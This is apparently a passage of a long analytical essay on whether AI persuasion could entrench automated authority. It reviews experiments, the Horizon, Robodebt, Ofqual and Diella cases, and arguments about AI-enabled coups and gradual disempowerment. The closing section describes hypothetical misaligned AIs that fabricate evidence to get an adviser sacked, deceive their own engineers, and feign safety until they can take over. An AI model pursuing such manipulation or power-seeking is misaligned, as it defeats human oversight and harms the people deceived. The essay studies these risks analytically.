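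Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read nothing about bias. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased even though their developers try to prevent it. The rest read that ChatGPT had learned from a lot of text that favoured the party they opposed. Half of them also read about Sam Altman, the chief executive of the company that makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The researchers could make Altman look like an opponent of either party by choosing which true statements and genuine photographs to show.

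On a scale from 0 to 4, the conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points among people who had read no warning. The reduction was 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 points, or 28% less, after the longer one. The share of people who completely abandoned their belief fell from 34% to 22%. The general warning made no detectable difference. People who had read the longer partisan warning wrote more and argued back more, so they don't seem to have simply stopped listening.

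The longer warning also lowered trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy by 0.24. The second effect is particularly relevant to automated authority because people who object to AI gathering information, one of its mildest uses in government, would probably also object to AI making the decisions. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, conversations with AI increased trust in it, even among people it had misled.

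DiGiuseppe and Robison measured these effects straight after the conversation, and they may fade with time. The warnings also left most of the persuasion intact. If a similar warning took 28% off the nine-point shift in the British experiments, about 6.5 points would remain. ChatGPT was telling people what most economists believe, so the warnings made them more likely to keep their mistaken beliefs. A critic of the benefit ministry could use the same kind of warning against an assistant that described the system accurately.

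### Blaming the technology

News about how politicians use AI can also turn people against AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports a June 2024 experiment in which 1,985 Americans were given either one of three short texts about campaigns or no text. One text described deception, such as fake videos and networks of automated accounts posing as ordinary citizens. Another described using AI to reach voters, and the third described using it to run a campaign office.

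Of the people who had read about deception, 38% agreed that governments should immediately stop and forbid the development and use of powerful AI systems for the time being, compared with 29% of those who had read nothing. The people who had read about deception also felt less in control of their own lives than people in the other groups.

In a second experiment, with 4,451 people, Jungherr and colleagues blamed the deception on either Democratic or Republican candidates. Neither party became measurably less popular, even among its opponents. But Democrats became more likely to support a ban on powerful AI, whichever party was blamed.

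People therefore seem to have blamed the technology more than the politicians who misused it. If journalists revealed that the benefit ministry had secretly influenced the assistants' answers, the AI system might lose support while the minister kept hers. But American voters are unusually loyal to their parties, and someone who reads one short text may react differently from someone who has followed a scandal for weeks. Jungherr and colleagues think repeated or more vivid coverage could have a larger effect than their texts did.

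Support for banning powerful AI is a less clear guide to how people see automated authority. Someone might fear the most advanced systems and still be happy for a simpler one to calculate her housing benefit. A nine-point rise in support for a ban probably means that some people would also be less willing to accept AI in government, but the experiment didn't measure that.

### The experiment that is missing

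Messages can evidently make people more or less favourable to automated decisions. The evidence is stronger for small, brief changes than for lasting ones, since only Margalit and Raviv followed up with participants after several days. The evidence is also stronger for changes in support than in perceived legitimacy. The researchers asked people whether they would like AI to make a decision or whether a process seemed fair, but not whether an AI system had the right to decide or whether they ought to obey it when they thought it was wrong.

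Most of the messages were short texts that researchers had written or selected. Only DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had an AI, ChatGPT, argue with participants, and the topic was economics. None of the studies had an AI argue at length for its own authority, which is the central worry.

It is hard to predict how persuasive such an AI would be. The workers in Margalit and Raviv's study found accuracy the most convincing argument for AI, and a chatbot could keep producing accuracy figures. But people might discount what an AI says in favour of AI, as they did with ChatGPT when they thought it supported the other party.

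An experiment to find out could start by giving everyone the same page about a benefit office where an AI system makes the decisions. The page would include the system's error rate and the fourteen-month wait for an appeal. Researchers would then assign people at random to one of four groups:

1. An AI argues for ten minutes that the system has the right to decide.
2. A person makes the same case in a text chat.
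3. An AI argues that only officials should decide.
4. An AI talks about travel.

Comparing the first and fourth groups would measure the effect of the AI's argument. The second group would show whether it matters that the AI is arguing for AI, though the researchers would have to match the length and pace of the two sides' messages. The third group would show whether it is easier to persuade people to accept automated authority or to reject it.

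Afterwards, the researchers would ask separately whether the system works well, whether it has the right to decide and whether claimants ought to accept a decision they think is wrong. They would also ask what any benefit office must offer to be fair, such as a hearing with a person, to see whether the argument had lowered people's standards.

Survey answers have no real consequences for the people who give them, so the experiment should also give people a real decision to accept or reject. A week later, a seemingly unrelated employer could offer the same people paid work, after which an AI system would cut part of their bonus for a debatable reason. They could appeal to a person, free of charge and anonymously, and get an answer the same day. Fear or hopelessness would then be unlikely to explain why someone didn't appeal, and fewer appeals in the first group than in the fourth would suggest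 that the AI's argument had made people more willing to accept its decisions. The employer could also ask each worker whether AI or a person should set the other workers' bonuses, to test whether people would let AI make binding decisions about others too.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 40% of people in the travel group say the system has the right to decide. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%, using the usual statistical threshold, the researchers would need about 1,530 people in each group, or more than 6,000 in all. They would need still more to question people again after six months, since many would drop out.

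If the AI had misled people, a long follow-up would also mean waiting months to correct them. The researchers could largely avoid this problem by allowing only accurate arguments and giving everyone the relevant facts at the start. They would still eventually have to tell people that the bonus cut was part of an experiment and pay them the amount that was cut.

The conversations could convince people that the system is accurate without making them less likely to appeal or more willing to let AI decide their colleagues' pay. The AI would then have persuaded them that it performs well, but not that it has the right to decide.

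## What kept failing automated systems in authority?

Experiments measure how a message changes opinions over days or weeks, but officials have defended faulty systems for years. The British Post Office, the Australian government and England's exam regulator all vouched for automated systems that harmed people, and Albania's government has made strong claims for an AI "minister" called Diella. None of these cases involved persuasion by generative AI. They are useful because courts, inquiries or official statistics later let us compare officials' claims with what happened.

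In each case, officials could keep the system running without convincing the people it harmed. They needed judges, ministers or board members to believe the official account, and everyone else to pay little attention.

### Horizon

From 1999, the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, to record transactions in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for losses. If Horizon calculated that a branch should have £20,000 in cash and the subpostmaster could count only £15,000, the Post Office would expect her to make up the £5,000 difference. But faults in Horizon could create a shortfall in the accounts when no money was missing.

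Many subpostmasters later testified that helpline staff told them nobody else was having such problems. They would have struggled to find out that this was false. Some would have been too ashamed to ask their colleagues. If one branch in 100 had a serious unexplained shortfall, and each subpostmaster knew 20 others well enough to discuss money, the chance that none of those 20 was affected would be 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%. Most victims who asked around would therefore have found nobody in the same position, even if every colleague answered honestly.

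The law also favoured the Post Office. English prosecutors once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament abolished this rule in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless there was evidence that it hadn't. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records with the best evidence of Horizon's faults. A subpostmaster could say that she didn't know where the money had gone, but this didn't show that Horizon was at fault, because a thief might say the same.

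The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports the public inquiry's estimate that courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that 236 people went to prison and that only 50 to 60 of those prosecuted avoided conviction.

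That is a conviction rate of about 95%. Many of the convictions depended on Horizon's figures, so they couldn't independently confirm those figures. To people who didn't know this, the rate would have looked like good evidence that the Post Office was accusing the right people. Each conviction made Horizon seem more reliable to them, and a new defendant's story less likely.

In 2009, *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and Alan Bates founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. Eventually 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, alleging that it had concealed facts about Horizon's reliability, including that Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office denied this and maintained that Horizon was "robust", according to a 2019 judgment published by The National Archives.

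The High Court ruled on the Horizon system itself on 16 December 2019, in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (2019). *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020), written by the subpostmasters' barristers, says that the court found numerous problems with Horizon and decided in their clients' favour. Mr Justice Fraser compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Post Office paid £58 million to settle the case, but City AM reports that most of it went on legal fees.

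In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions and found that the prosecutions were an abuse of the court's process. Hundreds of people still had criminal records. In the first week of January 2024, more than 10 million people watched ITV's drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. In May, Parliament passed a law that overturned convictions without requiring individual appeals. The police also set up a national investigation that month, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

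The decisive evidence about Horizon had therefore been public for more than four years before Parliament acted. The drama added little to that evidence, but it made millions of people care about it.

The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He concluded that a number of senior and less senior staff knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal. In *We apologise unreservedly* (Railton, 2025), the Post Office's chairman admitted that the organisation had not listened to postmasters.

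The subpostmasters had complained about Horizon for years. Because the Post Office assumed that the system was accurate, it treated each complaint as a reason to doubt the subpostmaster rather than Horizon.

### Robodebt

The Australian government introduced the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. The scheme compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with their tax records. Centrelink calculates benefits each fortnight, but the tax records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year. If someone didn't supply more detailed evidence, the system spread the income evenly over the period.

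A simplified example shows how this created false debts. Suppose a woman has no job for 13 fortnights and correctly receives a benefit of A$600 in each. She then finds work, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a recipient earns above A$200 a fortnight.

Her wages for the year are 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000. Spread over 26 fortnights, they come to A$1,000 each, so the system concludes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was unemployed. It cuts her benefit for each of those fortnights by

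0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400,

and it demands 13 × A$400 = A$5,200. She owes nothing.

Averaging would give the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so it was most likely to be wrong for people with irregular work, such as students and casual staff. The government had in effect made them responsible for proving its estimate wrong, which might require finding payslips several years old.

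Robodebt produced unlawful debts against more than 430,000 people, worth at least A$1.7 billion in total. Some claimants challenged them successfully. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt, but the hearings were private and the government didn't appeal. An appeal could have led to a public ruling that applied to everyone else. Claimants who won had their own debts reconsidered, while the government kept sending letters to people who had never heard of those rulings.

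The Australian Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that ministers dismissed or ignored concerns from victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts for almost five years. The Labor government had a political motive to criticise its Liberal predecessors, but the Royal Commission's findings were also severe. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports the commission's conclusion that deaths associated with the scheme had not led either responsible department to conduct a substantive review of the whole system.

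The government also tried to discredit people who complained in public. According to InDaily's *Shut this story down* (2023), Rachelle Miller, a former media adviser to human services minister Alan Tudge, told the Royal Commission in January 2023 that Tudge had requested the Centrelink files of people who had spoken to the media. She said that selected details went to journalists to "correct the record".

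In July 2023, the Commission found that Tudge had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems and discourage criticism. Tudge rejected this finding.

Releasing details from a claimant's file may persuade the public that she is unreliable. It also shows other claimants what could happen if they speak to a journalist. Like the "hard propaganda" in Huang's experiment, the tactic could keep people quiet without making them think better of the government. It could also hide the size of the problem, since a claimant who sees few others complaining may conclude that her case is unusual.

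In November 2019, after the government conceded the case, the Federal Court declared a debt based on averaging unlawful. The scheme ended in 2020. The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million because documents that emerged after the first settlement had strengthened the claimants' case.

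### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled A-level exams, which most universities use to select students. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to give each pupil a grade in each subject and to rank the pupils from strongest to weakest.

Ofqual then calculated the final grades with a statistical method it called standardisation. For each subject in each school, the method started from previous years' results. It adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than those earlier pupils, then assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

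Imagine a chemistry class of 20 in a school where nobody has recently earned an A\*, the top grade, and 5% of pupils have failed. If this year's class has a similar record in earlier exams, the method would award no A\* grades, however good the best pupil was, and would fail one pupil, even if the teachers thought all 20 deserved to pass. In very small classes, though, Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades, which tended to help private schools.

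Ofqual had a reasonable argument for making some adjustment. The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A and A\* grades from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%, according to Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020). Standardisation brought this down to 27.6%, so the national share of top grades was still higher than in 2019.

The method was designed to make national results credible, but pupils cared about their own grades. It could not identify which pupils would have done better than their school's past results suggested. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reports that it lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, or roughly 280,000 of about 718,000 entries, and raised only 2.26%.

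Ofqual gave a presentation on 21 July, before the results came out. Dennis Sherwood, a critic of the regulator, wrote in *Ofqual's Summer Symposium, Slide 12* (2020) that the presentation was presumably meant to reassure pupils, parents, universities and others that the grades would be robust and fair.

Officials and critics also disagreed about who had lost most. Carr, in Schools Week, reported that poorer pupils' grades had fallen further, while Ofqual said it had found "no evidence" of bias. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) shows that the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off pupils at A and A\*, but larger for poorer pupils at lower grades, so either side could cite true figures to support its case.

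Pupils received Ofqual's calculated grades on 13 August 2020. Some lost university places the same day, and protests soon followed. Four days later, the government and Ofqual abandoned the method. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that pupils would now get the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher.

### Diella

Albania's case differs from the others because nobody has yet shown that the system harmed anyone by making bad decisions. In September 2025, the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be a minister and help rid public contracts of corruption. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's website. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta en trama de licitaciones* that Albania's information society agency built Diella with technology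 from Microsoft and OpenAI.

The promise was that Albania's AI minister would make public tenders "100%" free of corruption. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes Rama arguing that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and doesn't fear reprisals. He said Albania is "a country of cousins", where completely fair dealings are difficult.

A corrupt official who writes the rules an AI system applies can control its decisions, even though software can't be bribed. For example, he could require every bidder to have five years' experience with a product that only his cousin's firm has ever installed. An AI system that applied this rule impartially would choose the cousin's firm. People also decide what data the system receives, who maintains it and whether anyone follows its advice.

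The government gave Diella a face and voice modelled on the actress Anila Bisha. Ta Nea reports that the digital minister had to answer critics in parliament who thought a non-human was unfit for the post. There is no good evidence that its answer persuaded anybody. Bisha has sued for €1 million. She says she agreed to the use of her likeness for the website's assistant but not for a minister, and that strangers now call her Diella. A court refused to suspend the system immediately but allowed the case to continue.

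The title carried little legal power. The president's decrees made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike these provisions down, and it rejected their request on 8 October 2026. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises the court's reasons, which were published on 9 November. The court described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality that helps process data in public tenders, and found nothing in the decrees that made it a member of the cabinet.

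This was only a partial victory for the government. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports that the court rejected the request because of limits on its jurisdiction and didn't confirm that the appointment was constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

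The court also said that a technological tool can't create, expand, transfer or replace powers that the law gives to officials. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the official or body with the legal power remains accountable for anything it does through AI. This makes it clear whom to blame, but the system could still make the decisions in practice if officials sign whatever it recommends, as the benefit ministry's caseworkers did.

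Events since the announcement have not supported the boldest claims. Pérez reports that Diella's role in tenders had not developed after a year. The agency that built it is under investigation over alleged tender-rigging. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of work by an organisation of investigative journalists, says there have been no convictions and Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders. The allegations are therefore not evidence that Diella is corrupt, but they show why it matters who controls a supposedly incorruptible system.

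Rama was still promoting Diella in September 2026. He told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

### Why some accounts lasted longer

The Post Office defended Horizon's reliability for about 20 years, Australia's government defended Robodebt for more than four, and Ofqual's method lasted four days. Four differences help to explain this:

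| | Horizon | Robodebt | 2020 grades | Diella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could victims find each other? | Rarely, for about ten years | Yes, increasingly, through online campaigns | Yes, on the same day | No known victims of its decisions |
| Who held the records? | The Post Office and Fujitsu | The government, while claimants had to find old payslips | Ofqual, but schools had the teachers' grades | The government |
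| Did courts presume the machine right? | Yes | No, but claimants had to disprove the debts in practice | The method ended before any court tested it | No, officials remain responsible |
| How visible were the errors? | They looked like theft or carelessness | Each person saw a debt, but not always the faulty sum | Pupils saw a grade below the one they expected | A losing bidder might never know |

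The official account lasted longest where victims were isolated, the operator held the evidence, courts trusted the computer, and the computer's errors looked like human misconduct. Hundreds of thousands of families receiving results on the same morning, and being able to compare them with what teachers had expected, led to the fastest collapse.

But three failures are too few to show which difference mattered most, and there are other explanations. The exam grades were easy to reverse because the government already had the teachers' grades and could award those instead. The Post Office would have had to admit that it had helped to send innocent people to prison. Exam results also affected many well-connected families at once, whereas Robodebt fell mainly on people with little money or influence. An institution may defend a system for longer simply because it has more to lose by admitting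 a fault.

Public belief in the systems' right to decide seems to have mattered less. Few members of the public in 2005 had any view on whether Horizon should settle a branch's accounts. Subpostmasters complied because of their contracts and the threat of prosecution, and many Robodebt claimants paid because they were frightened or couldn't prove that the government was wrong. A campaign for a failing system may therefore gain more from hiding the failure than from arguing that the system has a right to decide.

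### What AI could change

We can't tell from these cases what would have happened if people had relied on AI for information, so what follows is inference. At each of the four points, AI could either protect the official account or help expose it.

An assistant could make isolated victims easier to find. A subpostmaster who described her shortfall today might learn about the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance within seconds. But in the early years the group didn't exist, and there was little information available about Horizon's faults. An assistant might well have told her that there were no known problems, which is roughly what the helpline said. If 50 subpostmasters asked the same assistant about unexplained shortfalls, the company that runs it would have 50 similar complaints in its logs, while each subpostmaster would know only about her own. Whether anyone discovered the pattern would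 depend on whether the company looked for it and whom it told.

AI can't produce records that an institution refuses to release, but it could help people request the right ones and read them. The police investigating the Post Office scandal have eight million documents, far more than a group of subpostmasters could study by themselves. An institution could also use AI on the records it holds. Robodebt's officials selected details from the files of a few critics. With AI, a government could search every critic's file and draft a separate rebuttal to each. Its staff would only need to choose which true details to leave out, much as the ministries gained by choosing what their tests would reveal.

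A presumption that computers work correctly would be harder to overcome if nobody could say what a correct calculation looks like. Robodebt's error was simple enough to show by hand, and Ofqual published its method. An AI system that weighs thousands of details in a claimant's file may have no single step that a lawyer can challenge. It could also write a fluent explanation of each decision that doesn't reflect how it was made. A judge who found the explanation sensible might trust the system more than Horizon's bare columns of figures. But an AI system acting for the claimant could test thousands of similar cases for shared errors if the court gave it access to them, which is one reason why rights of appeal depend on access to evidence.

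AI could also make errors less visible by explaining them away one at a time. If AI had given every Robodebt claimant a personal explanation, it might have told one that she had filled in a form incorrectly and another that her employer had reported her wages late. Even if the two had met, they might not have realised that the same faulty calculation had produced both debts. Some subpostmasters repaid losses that had never occurred, and plausible explanations from an AI assistant might have convinced more of them that they had miscounted.

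Yet this is also where an independent assistant could help most. The woman in the Robodebt example could give it her letter, her payslips and the dates of her job, and ask whether the A$5,200 was right. It could show her in a few lines of arithmetic that she owed nothing, and do the same for other claimants. An assistant whose answers the government had shaped might instead tell her how to pay in instalments.

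## Could persuasion help someone take and keep power?

The Post Office and the Australian government already had power over the people they pursued, and their claims only helped them keep using it. Taking power over a whole country is harder, because many more people can stop it. There are three arguments that AI could make it easier. A small group could use AI to stage a coup. People could gradually give up their influence without anyone seizing it. Or a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could persuade people to give it power. These arguments mostly concern systems more capable than today's, so they rely more on reasoning and historical comparison than on experiments.

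### A coup with fewer accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, consider such a coup about as serious a risk as a takeover by AI itself, but much more neglected. A simple version of the argument has three premises:

1. To seize a state, plotters need many people to cooperate.
2. AI could do the work of many of those people.
3. A few plotters could control that AI and stop others from using equally capable AI against them.

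History supports the first premise. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. Those people can refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows the ruler. The second premise is more speculative because it requires AI that can run surveillance, weapons and administration with little human help. The third depends on who else has such AI. If the courts, the opposition and the rest of the army have equally good systems, the plotters gain much less.

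Persuasion doesn't appear in these premises, but it could do some of the same work as automation. Suppose a coup needs 50 officers, any one of whom could ruin it by refusing or by warning the government. Each is 95% likely to cooperate. The chance that all 50 do is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8%. The plotters could use AI to replace 40 of the officers, or they could persuade the officers until each was 99% likely to cooperate:

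| Officers needed | Each 95% likely to cooperate | Each 99% likely to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |

Either method alone raises the chance of success to about 60%, and both together raise it to 90%. But raising compliance from 95% to 99% means winning over four of every five officers who would have refused, and they are probably the hardest to persuade. Automation looks like the more reliable method, if the technology exists. The example also assumes that officers decide independently and that a single refusal makes the coup fail. In a real coup, many officers wait to see what the others do, so a plotter might only have to convince them that the coup is already succeeding.

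The wider public matters less on the day of a coup. Plotters don't need the public to think the coup is legitimate if most people stay at home for a week, and confusion might be enough to keep them there. An AI assistant that called reports of troops outside parliament "unconfirmed" could keep many people indoors without changing anyone's view of who should govern.

Acceptance becomes more useful once the plotters have to govern. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Margaret Levi's point that collecting taxes and keeping order depend on widespread voluntary compliance more than on constant coercion. *From Democracies to Autocracies* draws on research by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, who found that autocrats stay in power by combining acceptance with repression and co-optation, which means buying the support of potential rivals. A ruler who is short of one can rely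 more on the others.

### Influence that nobody seizes

People could also lose most of their influence without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and going on strike, and because these systems need people to function. If AI made people unnecessary, the second reason would disappear and the first would weaken, because a strike has no force when the employer doesn't need the strikers.

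In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Firms therefore mostly make things that workers want and can afford. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would no longer give people this influence over what firms make. Unless governments redistributed the profits, firms would increasingly produce for whoever had the money, which might be other automated firms.

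Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a competition among ideas and practices that spread from person to person. Many harmful ideas have spread this way, but an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could remove this limit. A minor example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make another company's model behave like Sydney.

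States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives governments a reason to educate people and listen to them. Governments that live off oil revenue need their citizens less and often answer to them less. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in where the money comes from.

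Kulveit and colleagues think that using one of these systems to protect people from another could backfire. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, so people who lose economic influence can lose political and cultural influence too. If the state responds by paying an income to everyone who has lost their job, they can afford to live, but the state gains economic power over them. Suppose half the voters depended on the automated benefit office. They would have a reason not to offend the ministry, which wouldn't need taxes from any of them. A state that regulated AI content to protect its citizens from manipulation would also gain more control over what they learn. Giving voters more direct power would help only if AI hadn't already distorted what they believe.

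None of these steps requires anyone to think that AI has a right to rule. A company automates because its rivals have, and a ministry does so because caseworkers are expensive. Persuasion would mainly delay opposition by making each step seem harmless or inevitable. Little persuasion might be needed. In the milder version of the scenario, people lose influence while they get richer, crime falls and public services improve. They would have good reasons to be satisfied, and a government could win their approval by telling the truth about its performance.

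Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe how losses in one system cause losses in another but pay little attention to organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance today in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to poison training data and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them to organise.

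This is a fair criticism of any prediction that people will slide quietly into irrelevance. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the machines came anyway. Kulveit and colleagues can also answer that those who hold out tend to lose to competitors who don't. The criticism and this answer can both be true if resistance works best early, while employers and governments still need people. In that case, a campaign that kept people calm for ten years might matter a great deal, even if its effects wore off afterwards.

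Jedlička also expects some people, whom he calls "AI-loyalists", to defend the new order because their jobs depend on it. Self-interest would motivate them more than any message, though messages could give them a respectable reason for their support. He adds that countries will probably develop differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government has tighter control of both AI and public debate. People therefore seem unlikely to lose influence at the same rate everywhere. However, Kulveit and colleagues warn that a country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might become poorer and weaker than countries that didn't.

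### An adviser with its own goals

The third argument is that an AI wouldn't need superhuman charm to help someone take power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong post, points out that people such as Lenin and Napoleon have taken over countries, so it is possible. An AI somewhat better at politics than they were could choose an ambitious person and help them rise. More realistically, it could back many such people and concentrate on those who made progress.

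Most people who want to become dictators fail, and those who succeed are often lucky. The post accepts this but argues that an AI could wait for a lucky opportunity, as Lenin waited for a war, and could support many candidates at once. If each candidate had a 1% chance of taking power, and their chances were independent, supporting 100 of them would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

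But backing many candidates also increases the risk of discovery. If each candidate had a 2% chance of revealing what the AI was doing, the chance that at least one of the 100 would do so would be about 87%. The strategy therefore works only if discovery is very rare or nobody acts on it.

The post suggests that the heads of AI companies would be the first targets. They tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone else, are biased towards things they helped create. An AI that won over one of them could gain influence over software that runs almost everywhere and over the hundreds of millions of people who use the company's chatbot. This explains why company heads would be worth persuading, but it is weak evidence that persuading them would be easy. They also have staff whose job is to find out whether the models deceive people.

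The post's main evidence that AI can already control people is "AI psychosis", in which users develop delusions during long conversations with a chatbot and sometimes wreck their own lives. These users are probably more mentally ill than average, as the post grants, and they would make poor conspirators. One commenter doubts that AI will soon be superhuman at persuasion at all, because people evolved to persuade each other but not to do advanced mathematics. AI has since beaten champion debaters in short text conversations, which counts against this view, but changing a stranger's opinion of a housing policy is very different from recruiting a follower.

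*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, another forum post, gives a more plausible picture of how this might happen. In its scenario, an AI advises a busy politician, who has good reason to believe it because it has been right many times. The AI tells her that her longest-serving human adviser is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has spent surprisingly little time at work over the past week, a think tank report finds fault with his past advice, and angry emails arrive about an issue he told her to ignore. The AI produced or influenced all of this evidence. When she asks it for the case against its claim, it gives her the weakest arguments available.

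Her mistake would be to treat these sources as independent. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 1% chance that her adviser is disloyal, and each of six reports is twice as likely to appear if he is disloyal as if he isn't. If the reports are independent, each one doubles the odds, so together they multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to about 39%. If all six repeat the same AI's claim, they should count as one report, and the probability rises only to about 2%. Because she doesn't know that the reports have a common source, she could reason well from what she knows and still sack an innocent man.

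The post deliberately assumes a worst case in which AIs try hard to deceive people, different models cooperate, and nobody has taken precautions. It is more convincing about the opportunity, because officials are already bringing AI into their work. In January 2026, for example, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's generative AI inside the Pentagon's network.

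The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that an AI has reason to control people only if it is neither too weak nor too strong. A weak AI couldn't control them, and a very strong one would gain little from their labour and have little to fear from them. An AI between these extremes might want people to work for it and not switch it off. Force would be risky, because people would retaliate with whatever AI they still controlled. Bales thinks the AI might do better to trade with them, though he notes that it could also use economic pressure and manipulation.

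Persuasion would therefore be most valuable to an AI during a period that might be short or never occur. Bales takes seriously the possibility that any system able to control people will also be able to do without them. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks what a persuasive AI would do with its power if it couldn't run a civilisation by itself. Another commenter replies that it would convince everyone that AI is safe, speed up the building of robots, and take over once it no longer needed people.

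A coup by people could also help such an AI take power. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that plotters who use AI to seize power have to trust it and can't easily use other people to control it. The AI could then keep the power for itself. It might only need to persuade the plotters, who would already want to believe it was loyal.

### Who would have to believe what?

The three arguments involve different audiences, and what each would have to believe is often much less than "AI has the right to rule":

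| Audience | What they would have to believe | How many |
|---|---|---|
| The public | During a coup, that events are lawful or that resisting is hopeless. Afterwards, that the rulers ought to stay or that nobody can remove them | Enough to prevent mass protest or defeat at an election, which in a large country means millions |
| Officials and soldiers | That an order is lawful, or that a particular claim is true | Anyone able to block the decision, from a single minister to thousands of soldiers |
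| AI developers' staff | That a model is safe, or that an unusual change to it is routine | Those able to notice and stop the problem, perhaps a few dozen |

Experiments on persuasion provide at least some guidance on how AI could influence the public. A shift of a few points in average opinion could decide a close referendum on automated government. But real campaigns have had trouble getting people's attention, and people who are resigned to their rulers may not stay that way once the rulers look weak. Persuading the public seems most useful for keeping power, and for preventing a backlash while people gradually lose theirs.

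Officials and soldiers are a smaller audience, and one false belief may be enough to win their help. A general who would never support a dictatorship might send troops to parliament if he thought the opposition was about to seize it, without changing his view of who has the right to govern. Average effects are a poor guide here because a plotter may need one particular person. A message that convinces 60% of generals doesn't help if the general in charge of the capital is among the other 40%, although the plotter could study that general and try again. A large army is harder to deceive than a single minister, because soldiers who receive a strange order can check with each other.

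Developers' staff matter because they can change the model. If an official noticed that an AI adviser kept repeating a falsehood, she could tell the company, which could retrain it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests that this might be easier than convincing everyone in government that the AI was wrong. An AI that deceived the engineers responsible for it could remove this protection for everyone else. A company head who wanted the model to secretly serve him would have to convince the same engineers that his changes were innocent, or hide the changes from them.

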